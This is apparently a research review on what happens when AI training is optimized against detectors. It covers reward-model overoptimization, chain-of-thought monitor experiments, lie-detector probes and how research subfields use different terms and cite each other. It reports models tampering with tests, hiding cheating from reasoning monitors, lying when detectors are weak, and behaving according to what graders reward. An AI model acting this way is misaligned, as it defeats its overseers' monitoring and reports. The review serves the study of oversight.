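*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is better.

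*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. It proves an upper limit on the gain in true quality for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

largest possible gain = σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons that people have made between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the curly brackets sets the limit. While K is smaller, moving further from the original model can help. Once K is larger, the data contain no more information to exploit, and moving further only adds risk.

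Extra data raises the limit very little, because M appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 38%. In experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in true quality.

The same pattern of early improvement appears with monitors of reasoning text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives the full account of OpenAI's 2025 experiment. The researchers first used a monitor only to observe the model. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, the model found two ways of cheating that spread to nearly every coding task. A monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught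 95% of these cheats, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%. If the reasoning text stopped being informative, a monitor could therefore miss many more cheats.

In the second part, they trained a less advanced model on coding tasks that it could pass either by fixing the code or by tampering with the tests. A program detected cheating by restoring the original tests and running them. The monitor received only the reasoning text, and the model earned a reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing.

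The penalized model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly than an unpenalized one, even as it evaded the monitor. For a fairer comparison, Baker and colleagues then used the monitor to filter the unpenalized model's solutions. The model tried each task up to 32 times, and they kept the first solution the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalized model still solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating rose quickly, while cheating in the unpenalized model's filtered solutions stayed low. Midway through training, however, the unpenalized model often failed to produce any solution the monitor would accept.

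A developer who knew when the change would come could stop training just before it. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they had a program that recognized cheating, but they point out that such a program may not be available for more complicated tasks. The experiment also made evasion easier because the monitor never saw the model's actions. The cheating was simple enough that a monitor with access to them would have had a good chance of noticing it.

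### Effects on text that no detector reads

OpenAI's remedy is to train only against monitors of the final output. This would also limit the damage from accidents, since developers have sometimes unintentionally exposed reasoning text to graders in production training. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy on puzzle tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B.

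They first penalized the model for using a particular word in its final explanation. The word also became rarer in the model's reasoning, which was not penalized, and in some runs it disappeared entirely. This is weak evidence on its own, because training may have made the word less likely everywhere. In another experiment, they therefore altered the task to have no honest solution and used a language model as a judge to penalize explanations that revealed cheating. The model came to mention the cheating less in both its explanation and its reasoning.

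The model passed the task 93.8% of the time without the penalty and 82.6% of the time with it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the note, pointed out that the drop could mean the penalty had reduced cheating, since every pass required it. One of the note's writers replied with a run four times as long, in which the pass rate was 87% and the reasoning revealed even less. That result favors obfuscation over Shah's explanation, but it comes from a single run.

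Shah's other objections are harder to answer. The cheating was easy and needed hardly any reasoning, there was only one task, and the training came close to rewarding obfuscation directly. The formal paper that followed, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, reports two changes to training that improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance. The effect on reasoning text is therefore real enough that OpenAI's remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but developers may be able to reduce the effect.

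Training may also affect how a model responds to graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that seeks reward and a model that just does good work look the same whenever the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

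They then counted how often each copy used the style and subtracted one rate from the other:

grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the user prefers it)

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap.

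Højmark and colleagues measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over the course of training. It stayed small when the documents set users against developers and left out the grader. In two honesty tests, the late version was much more likely than the early one to change its behavior depending on whether the documents said the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

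To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. The model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second such model, with a weaker tendency to exploit these flaws, showed a much smaller change.

This result matters for held-out detectors. Keeping a detector out of training prevents the model from learning that detector's particular errors, but a reward-seeking model can still behave well whenever it recognizes that something is grading it. The result isn't evasion in the strict sense, because coding styles are harmless and nobody was training o3 against a detector of misbehavior. It is also unclear how far the result applies to released models, since the measurements come from one run before any safety training.

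### When models became honest

The lie-detector experiments by Cundy and Gleave are the best evidence that training against a detector can teach either honesty or evasion. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts facts given earlier in the conversation. The detector was a simple probe on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They fitted it on 5% of the examples, and its only role in training was to help label the rest. Afterward, GPT-4o classified the model's answers to new questions as deceptive or not, matching human judgments 91% of the time.

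When the model learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own answers and receiving scores for them, how often it lied depended heavily on the lie detector's accuracy. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of about 70–75%.

This threshold is more than twice the one-third rate at which a typical lie stops being advantageous, probably because training found and reinforced kinds of lie that the detector missed.

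A penalty for moving away from the starting model could compensate for a mediocre detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought the rate of lying toward zero. When the detector caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty had no more effect than stopping training early. The two results fit together fairly well if the lies that escape the detector are far from anything the starting model would write, because keeping the model close to its starting point may then be enough to make it honest.

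Cundy and Gleave also tried a method that trains the model on fixed pairs of answers instead of letting it experiment. The model lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates, and in 15% when the detector caught 82% of lies. The labels nearly account for this result, so it may not be a success for the detector. The simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 5% of the time. At a detection rate of 82%, they therefore preferred the lie in about 17% of pairs. The model seems to have lied about as often as the raters preferred lies, without learning which lies would escape detection.

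Learning from fixed pairs does not always protect a detector, either. Nicks and colleagues used the same method to make AI-written text harder to detect, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning worked much worse for this. The pairs probably explain the difference from Cundy and Gleave's result. Nicks and colleagues paired passages from the same model and ranked them only by the detector's score, so the pairs could teach only what affected that score. Cundy and Gleave paired a true answer with a false one, and most of their labels favored the true answer.

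The lie detector in these experiments remained partly useful after models learned to evade it. The model that lied in 93% of its answers kept most of those lies below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. Lowering the threshold could have caught them, with more false alarms. The theoretical prediction that a detector catches none of the misbehavior that remains after training against it is exact for a detector that only answers yes or no, but somewhat too pessimistic for one that gives a score.

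Cundy and Gleave recommend training with lie detectors only if the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the model stays close to an honest starting point, and a held-out monitor checks for evasion. They also advise against methods that encourage exploration. They are unsure whether this would work for much larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models also need fewer examples, so they might learn from the detector's rare misses. All of the experiments used one dataset and started from models that their developer had already trained to be honest.

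In earlier experiments, researchers artificially rewarded the model directly for harmful output. *The Obfuscation Atlas* instead uses a coding task where cheating arises by itself, because passing the tests is easier than writing a general solution. Both forms of obfuscation that the paper names appeared, but the policy became honest when the probe's penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model were both large enough. An earlier abstract said that such settings "can yield honest policies", while the conference version says that they "reliably yield" them.

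That is direct evidence against the lesson as a universal rule. It also agrees with the policy-gradient argument, since writing honest text is one way to avoid a penalty that affects only what the model writes. A developer would still need an independent check of honesty to find out what counts as large enough in a new task.

The most practical success is *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. It used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts. One set of probes finds factual claims in the model's answer and estimates which are false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each suspicious claim. Another set grades the retractions and corrections, and these grades form part of the reward.

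The headline result is a reduction of 58% in false claims, but most of it doesn't come from the model becoming more truthful by itself. The paper divides the total into three parts:

- 10 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points come from placing the corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
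- 13 points come from the corrections fixing the claims they were meant to fix.

The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when its corrections were kept out of the text. The original model, with the same probes and corrections but no training, achieved a comparable reduction. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using probes to monitor answers, and the lesson about detector evasion does not apply to monitoring.

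Several checks supported the part of the reduction that comes from training. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. A grader with web search also confirmed the reduction. The probes that had supplied the reward selected good corrections equally well whether they used the trained model's activations or the original model's.

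The design helps explain this. During training, the probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward. The model also always had an honest option, because it could retract any claim it was unsure of. Training lasted only 360 steps, and *Features as Rewards* says that further optimization might plausibly lead to evasion. The probes that search for false claims supplied no reward, so their continued usefulness is a weaker test than the continued usefulness of the probes that supplied it.

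Another approach is to reward a model for being easy to monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another. Suppose a model cheats on half of its tasks. If its reasoning text always reveals whether it cheated, reading the text provides one bit of information about that. If the text reads the same in both cases, it provides zero bits, and no monitor can use it to detect the cheating.

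Anwar and colleagues show that monitoring requires some mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, but that this is not sufficient because a monitor may fail to extract the information. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model reasons in French while its monitor understands only English. A better monitor would solve that problem, but no monitor can recover information that the text no longer contains.

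An earlier version of this work, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, proposes two training objectives that raise monitorability, one of which relies on an oracle (a source of correct answers). A model that loses reward for each flag gains from uninformative reasoning, and these objectives reverse that incentive by rewarding informative reasoning. The results still need to be checked because the objectives are proxies for informativeness, but they direct the optimization toward preserving the monitor's evidence.

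| Setting | Detector | Outcome | Condition that seems to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | Ten add-on detectors | An informed attacker evaded all ten | The attacker knows the detector and has no honest option |
| AI-written text | Classifiers and statistical tests | Evasion, which often spread to other detectors | The text is machine-written whatever the model does |
| Answers to prompts | Reward model | Quality rose and then fell | Distance from the original model, and the amount of preference data |
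| Coding, with a penalty on reasoning text | Language model that reads only the reasoning | Less cheating, but the monitor missed nearly all that remained | How long training continues |
| Puzzles, with a penalty on outputs | Judge that reads only the final explanation | The reasoning revealed less as well | The task has no honest solution, and one model writes both texts |
| Capabilities training of o3 | No misbehavior detector in training | Behavior depended more on what the grader seemed to reward | The amount of reinforcement learning |
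| Questions with a true and a false answer | Lie-detecting probe | Between 8% and 93% lies under reinforcement learning | Detector accuracy, exploration and closeness to an honest starting model |
| Coding, with a penalty from a probe | Deception probe | Honesty or obfuscation | The size of both penalties |
| Factual claims | Probes that read a frozen copy of the model | Fewer false claims, and the probes still worked | The model can always retract, and training was short |
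| Training for monitorability | Monitor of reasoning text | Better monitorability | The reward favors informative reasoning |

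## Terminology: what each subfield calls the same thing

The papers on these experiments describe similar set-ups in different words. If the vocabulary explanation is right, the lesson failed to spread because people searched for earlier work using their own subfield's terms. This could easily happen. *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide to making papers easier to find, advises authors to use terms common in the related literature so that database searches turn up their work. A researcher who searched for "chain-of-thought monitoring" in 2025 had little chance of finding a 2017 paper on detecting altered pictures.

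### Matching the terms

Work on adversarial examples borrows its language from computer security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the attacker an adversary and the permitted size of the change to an input the perturbation budget. It says that anyone who proposes a defense should state the adversary's assumed goals, knowledge and capabilities, then test the defense with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls these attacks the "de facto standard" for evaluating defenses.

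Research on reward models takes its terms from reinforcement learning and statistics. Gao and colleagues write about a policy (the model in training), a proxy reward model and KL distance, which they also call KL divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers reward hacking, overoptimization and Goodhart's law under one heading and recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgments, among other tests.

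The vocabulary for monitors is newer and less settled. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, write about "optimization pressure" on reasoning text. The pressure is direct when the reward depends on the reasoning, and indirect when, for example, training on final answers also changes the reasoning. They ask developers to evaluate monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six such evaluations. In each, a monitor sees a model's reasoning but not its answer, and must predict something about the model's behavior. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) prefers the term "encoded reasoning" for one way reasoning stops being readable.

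| Role | Adversarial examples | Reward models | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Defense, in Carlini and colleagues | Proxy reward model, in Gao and colleagues | CoT monitor, in Korbak and colleagues |
| Optimizer | Adversary, in Carlini and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in Gao and colleagues | Optimization pressure, in Korbak and colleagues |
| Limit on optimization | Perturbation budget, in Carlini and colleagues | KL distance, in Gao and colleagues | Amount of optimization pressure, in Korbak and colleagues |
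| Failure | Adversarial example, in Carlini and colleagues | Overoptimization, in Gao and colleagues | CoT obfuscation, in Anwar and colleagues; obfuscated hacking, in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* |
| Recommended test | Adaptive attack, in Tramèr and colleagues | Held-out human judgments, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Monitorability evaluation, in *The First Few Tokens Matter*; out-of-band behavioral check, in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* |

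The terms in each row play the same role, but they are not always interchangeable. An adversary intends to defeat the defense, while optimization pressure involves no intent. A developer who knew the work on adversaries could reasonably have thought it was about protection against hostile outsiders and had no bearing on an ordinary training run. That supports the vocabulary explanation to some extent, but a more neutral word would not have removed the difference, because the adversary in those papers really is hostile.

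The subfields have no common unit for limits on optimization. A perturbation budget often limits how much any single pixel can change, whereas KL distance compares whole distributions of answers. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance even to compare two ways of optimizing against the same reward model, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n sampling. They add that a tiny but well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behavior within a small "KL budget". Monitors don't have a unit yet, and Korbak and colleagues list as an open question what kinds and amounts of pressure leave reasoning monitorable.

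The subfields differ most in the tests they recommend. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails once in a billion tries, because a million tries have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure. An adaptive attacker searches for that failure. The evaluations in *The First Few Tokens Matter* mostly measure average performance instead, using the geometric mean of a monitor's accuracy when the property it looks for is present and its accuracy when the property is absent. A monitor with accuracies of 90% and 40% scores 60%, and the score is calculated the same way whether or not anyone tried to fool the monitor. But Korbak and colleagues suggest that evaluations might need a red team, a group that plays the attacker, so this idea from security had reached work on monitors by 2025.

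### Two meanings of "obfuscation"

Sometimes two subfields use the same word for different things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, and these defenses looked strong because they left such attacks without a useful one. Images that could fool the classifiers still existed, and the paper's attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

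They chose the word because the defense's creator is the one who obfuscated the gradient. Later work kept this meaning. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines obfuscated gradient methods as a class of defense mechanisms. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) uses "gradient obfuscation" for what makes many randomized defenses look more robust than they are.

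In work on monitors, "obfuscation" describes something the monitored model does. Korbak and colleagues worry that future models may deliberately obfuscate their reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues use "CoT obfuscation" for a possible result of optimization pressure on the reasoning text. In work on obfuscated gradients, the word refers instead to a defect in a defense. The remedies differ too. A stronger attack exposes obfuscated gradients, but a developer whose model hides its reasoning may have to change how they train it.

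Both meanings involve a test that finds nothing although the problem is still there. Athalye and colleagues warn in their title of "a false sense of security", and Korbak and colleagues warn of "a false sense of safety".

The older work covers a closer match to the detector-evasion lesson under "gradient masking", a broader term for defenses that lack useful gradients. In some of these defenses, the masking was learned. Developers had trained a classifier against an attack, which served as a detector of weaknesses, and the classifier learned to make the attack fail without becoming robust. Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that mask gradients by design, to distinguish them from those that learn to do so. A researcher on monitors who looked up "obfuscation" in this literature would therefore find the less relevant kind, masking by design.

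### Measured effects of jargon

Several groups have measured whether specialized language keeps research from spreading, though none studied AI safety. *Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) grouped papers from the digital library JSTOR into fields by their citations, then used phrases in the full texts to estimate how efficiently each field could communicate with the others. Efficiency fell as fields got farther apart in the citation network, at a rate that varied by field. Jargon had fragmented the ecological sciences, while the social sciences were relatively integrated. These measurements don't show whether fields stop citing each other because their language has diverged or their language diverges because they have stopped reading each other.

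*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) is the most relevant study because it separately measures the two problems that appear in AI safety: words specific to a field, and common words that a field uses in a special sense. "Bias", for example, means one thing in statistics and another in optoelectronics. The study covers 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. Subfields in mathematics and technology often gave common words special senses, so AI safety's use of "obfuscation" is typical.

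The study then compared the share of each kind of jargon in an abstract with the article's citations in its first five years, adjusting for factors such as the number of authors and the usual citation rate of the journal or conference. Converted to percentages, the results for computer science show that abstracts with 10 percentage points more field-specific words tended to receive about 8% fewer citations, while those with 10 points more common words used in special senses tended to receive about 7% more.

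Results were more consistent for interdisciplinary impact, which is higher when citations come from many dissimilar subfields. Field-specific words were associated with lower interdisciplinary impact in all 19 broad fields studied. In computer science, common words used in special senses had almost as strong a negative association. Jargon can therefore be harmless or even useful for reaching colleagues and still be associated with a narrower readership, as the vocabulary explanation requires.

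Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles about caves, a subject that geologists, biologists and anthropologists describe with different vocabularies. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received significantly fewer citations. Kornei (2021), in the New York Times article *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?*, reported that the study's jargon list had about 1,500 terms and that no article with more than 450 citations had any of them in its title.

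Noichl (2021), in *Jargon for Trouble*, tried a similar analysis on philosophy papers. Papers with simpler titles seemed to be cited more, with a difference of 0.92 citations after ten years, or about 14% of the average ten-year-old paper's 6.45 citations. This figure is only a rough guide because Noichl was using the statistical method for the first time and asked others to check the work.

Some of the evidence favors jargon. Kornei also described a study of nearly 20,000 grant proposals in which abstracts with fewer common words tended to win more money. *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, by Reagans, Burt and Liu, notes that jargon can strengthen cohesion within a group but hinder the transfer of knowledge between disciplines. Authors may therefore have good reasons to keep using terms that outsiders don't search for.

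All of the citation studies report associations. A paper on a narrow topic will probably contain more jargon and have fewer potential readers, so it would get few citations even if it used plain words. The results are also hard to apply to AI safety. *Words as Gatekeepers* counts single words, but "reward model", "adversarial example" and "chain of thought" are phrases. Its categories are also so coarse that the most common label for papers at one of the main machine-learning conferences is mathematics rather than machine learning. Its data would not show a barrier between two groups who both attend that conference.

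### Terms that occur together in AI safety papers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines the vocabulary of AI safety with a graph linking terms that occur in the same title or abstract. The graph draws on 383 papers selected from nearly 2,800 search results, and its terms form four clusters. The largest covers the motives for safety research, such as trust, accountability and human well-being. The others cover safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks and defenses.

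Adversarial attacks were in a separate cluster from reinforcement learning, the method that later produced evasion in language models. Separate vocabularies would produce this graph, but so would separate communities, or two groups that read each other's work closely but worked on different problems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh emphasize the overlap, and give adversarial robustness as an example of a concept that researchers on present risks and researchers on long-term risks both use.

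The review can't test the explanation for monitors, because its search ended in November 2023, before most of the experiments on reasoning text. It concentrates on peer-reviewed papers and leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion takes place. A paper also had to contain some form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords, unless it was found through the references of 11 influential papers. The search could easily have missed work that described the same problem in other words.

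### Goodhart's law as a common word

The main objection to the vocabulary explanation is that a shared term already existed, since Gao and colleagues had tied discriminators and reward models to Goodhart's law in 2022. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* presents its own monitor experiments as an instance of reward-model overoptimization. Between the two papers, several groups ran experiments on training against monitors and probes. They should have had less left to discover if the lack of a shared term had been the only obstacle.

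The objection is weaker for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues don't mention Goodhart's law when they explain how seven defenses failed. But Korbak and colleagues don't name it either when they warn about optimization pressure, and at least one of that paper's dozens of authors had very likely heard of it.

Like "obfuscation", "Goodhart's law" covers several different things. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adopts, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak and strong forms. People who agreed that the law applied could therefore still disagree about what to do, so a common explanation would have been more useful than a common name.

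Adversarial examples are a better case for the vocabulary explanation. In 2013, security researchers published on "evasion attacks" against machine learning, and a separate group described similar failures in neural networks, which became known as adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli complained about rediscovery in 2017, and by 2019 Carlini and colleagues had credited both groups. Researchers made the connection fairly soon after someone pointed it out, as the vocabulary explanation predicts. But the two groups also came from different communities, so the delay may have had little to do with vocabulary.

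Differences in terminology between subfields can't explain mistakes that recur within one subfield. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against an attacker unaware of them solely to show that some failed even then. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this purpose explicit, and discouraged others from citing the earlier paper to justify such a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues then defeated thirteen defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. The inventors knew the right term and attempted the right test, but carried it out incompletely.

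A similar thing happened with obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of the problem and cautioned that the signs might not identify every case. According to Popovic and colleagues, researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. This happened even though everyone involved used the same vocabulary and the subfield had already learned not to trust defenses tested only on fixed attacks.

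Published text is limited evidence of what researchers knew when they designed their experiments. A paper may lack a term because its authors thought the idea was obvious, and it may cite earlier work because a reviewer asked for the reference after the experiments were finished. At least one person knew two of the vocabularies well, since Aleksander Mądry is an author of both the 2019 guide to testing defenses and the 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning. Better evidence would come from researchers who remember searching for earlier work, finding nothing, and later recognizing it under another name.

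## Citations and co-authorship: whether the subfields read each other

If the lesson failed to spread because researchers worked in separate communities, then papers in one subfield should rarely cite those in another, and few people should have published in both. Something similar had already happened within research on adversarial examples, where newcomers overlooked about ten years of earlier work.

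### The research that deep-learning papers overlooked

According to Biggio and Roli, security researchers knew before 2010 that attackers could fool linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence such as the words in an email, and had already proposed countermeasures. They also had places to publish. A 2007 workshop led to a special issue of *Machine Learning*, and a separate workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Yet a growing number of papers on deep networks treated 2014 as the start of the field.

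The groups who found the problem in neural networks started from different questions. Biggio's group wanted to know whether attackers could get past spam and malware detectors. Christian Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they had little reason to look up papers on spam. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. They expected it to affect something visible, such as the background or the shape of an object, and were surprised when it was almost imperceptible.

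The oversight caused problems. A type of attack that Biggio's group had already described defeated a defense called distillation. Newcomers also tended to assume that an adversarial example should differ as little as possible from the original, because Szegedy and colleagues had been studying small changes. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker will make the largest change the situation allows, so a test limited to tiny changes is a poor measure of security.

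The separation between communities can't fully explain this. Biggio and Roli found the wrong starting date in papers on computer security as well as computer vision, so some security researchers had overlooked their own field's history.

Security researchers also made the mistake that Carlini and Wagner later found in work on image detectors. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tested it against the most aggressive attack they could think of. The attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they credited the detector's nonlinear design. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group read the paper and designed an attack that defeated nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov then used that attack to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable. The two groups belonged to one community and read each other's work,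 which probably helped them correct the mistake, though it didn't prevent it.

### What three key papers cite

The reference lists of three papers, one each on reward models, reasoning monitors and probes, show how much each paper draws on the other subfields.

| Paper | Adversarial examples | Overoptimization | Monitors and probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Cited as a closely related field | Its own subject | Published before most of this work |
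| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Not cited | Cites Gao and colleagues twice | Its own subject |
| Cundy and Gleave, 2025 | Not cited | Does not cite Gao and colleagues | Cites Baker and colleagues |

Gao and colleagues cite four papers showing that many kinds of neural network can be fooled and four on measuring or improving robustness, including the 2019 guide to testing defenses by Carlini and colleagues. They also mention adversarial robustness as a source of remedies for overoptimization. They cite no papers on adversarial examples from before 2013, so the early work on spam is missing. Their experiments don't use methods from the adversarial robustness literature.

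Baker and colleagues list 76 references. They cite Gao and colleagues once for the claim that more capable models may find exploits that are harder to monitor, and once for a technical point about how far two optimization methods can move a model from its starting point. Neither citation concerns the finding by Gao and colleagues that is most relevant to Baker and colleagues' own, that optimizing against a learned score helps at first and then does harm. The claim about capability fits Gao and colleagues' warning about future models better than it fits their data, in which a larger language model overoptimized about as much as a smaller one.

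Baker and colleagues use the idea of an adversarial example without a reference, writing that any bad behavior left after filtering with an imperfect monitor "will be adversarial with respect to the monitor". They discuss earlier work on process supervision at more length. Process supervision means giving a model feedback on its reasoning steps as well as its final answer. Earlier researchers had generally considered this safer, and the research organization Ought had called it "safety by construction". Training against a monitor of reasoning text is a form of process supervision, so the experiment did more than repeat what people knew about classifiers, because it gave readers of the process supervision literature a reason to reconsider whether the method was safer.

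Cundy and Gleave cite Baker and colleagues mainly to contrast a monitor placed directly in the reward with a probe that only helps label training examples. They also cite a favorable precedent by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who used a probe to make a model less sycophantic. Cundy and Gleave's 35 references don't include Gao and colleagues or any paper on adversarial examples. Yet they took precautions against reward hacking when training their reward model, and they note that adversarial wording can fool their lie detector.

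They quote Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, about measures and targets, but cite Goodhart's 1975 paper for it, which also suggests that citations are an unreliable guide to what researchers have read. Gao and colleagues credit the modern formulation to Hoskin.

Each of the three papers connects to older work through the most closely related paper it cites. A reader who started with Cundy and Gleave could follow the citations to Baker and colleagues, then to Gao and colleagues, and then to the 2019 guide, which credits the security researchers. But few readers follow references through four papers, and nothing in the paper on probes suggests that doing so would be worthwhile.

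The author lists show much closer contact than the citations do. Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman wrote a 2021 roadmap for safety research together. Schulman and Leo Gao wrote the 2022 paper on overoptimization. Gao and Aleksander Mądry worked on the 2025 paper about reasoning monitors, and Mądry had written the 2019 guide with Carlini. Co-authorship therefore connects these four people in a loop that spans all three subfields. The subfields had some contact, though a handful of prominent papers can't show how common such links are.

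Co-authorship also limits what anyone can conclude from a missing citation. Mądry was one of Baker's co-authors, so ignorance can't explain why their paper doesn't cite work on adversarial examples. Gleave had co-written a 2022 paper on reward models that Gao and colleagues cite. Authors leave out references for many reasons, such as thinking the connection is obvious or doesn't help explain the result. A count of citations between subfields would therefore underestimate what their leading researchers knew. It might be a better guide to what a newcomer would learn from the papers.

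### Network studies and an ethnography

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select those on either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their main network contains the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers and links any two who wrote one together.

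They report that 83.1% of the links connect authors in the same group, significantly more than in randomized versions of the network. This result depends on how papers and authors are labeled. A paper counts as mixed if it matches keywords from both lists, and authors are labeled by the keywords in all their papers. By this method, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, so the two groups look less separate than they would from the 83.1% figure alone.

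Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They conclude that contact between the groups depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, whatever they work on. Their measure of reachability is better evidence of a divide, because only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

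None of this measures the divide between research on adversarial examples, reward models and monitors. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from surveys organized around problems that include reward hacking and robustness, so all three subfields would probably fall within their safety group. They chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that people can learn from work without collaborating on it. Their method could measure the divide if someone labeled the papers by subfield, but it would miss preprints and company reports.

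In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", in the journal *First Monday*. It covers web forums, career advising, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A community with its own forums could be slow to pick up ideas from computer security, or could spread an idea quickly once a member had posted it there. The ethnography is about one community's culture and doesn't measure how much its members knew about adversarial examples, so it can't settle the matter either.

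Reference lists don't show whether a paper's main claim was independently checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of such checks in ten papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. None of the ten mentioned an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone, and his 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that mention such a check runs up to about 28%.

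In work on adversarial examples, independent tests like Carlini and Wagner's showed that many defenses failed. A researcher can cite that literature without adopting the practice of letting outsiders attack new methods, which may be the more useful thing to borrow.

### Where the subfields publish

Research on adversarial examples has appeared at both machine-learning and security conferences. The 2007 workshop took place at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference, and researchers still present new defenses at leading security conferences. Research on reward models also appears at machine-learning conferences, including Gao and colleagues' paper at ICML in 2023.

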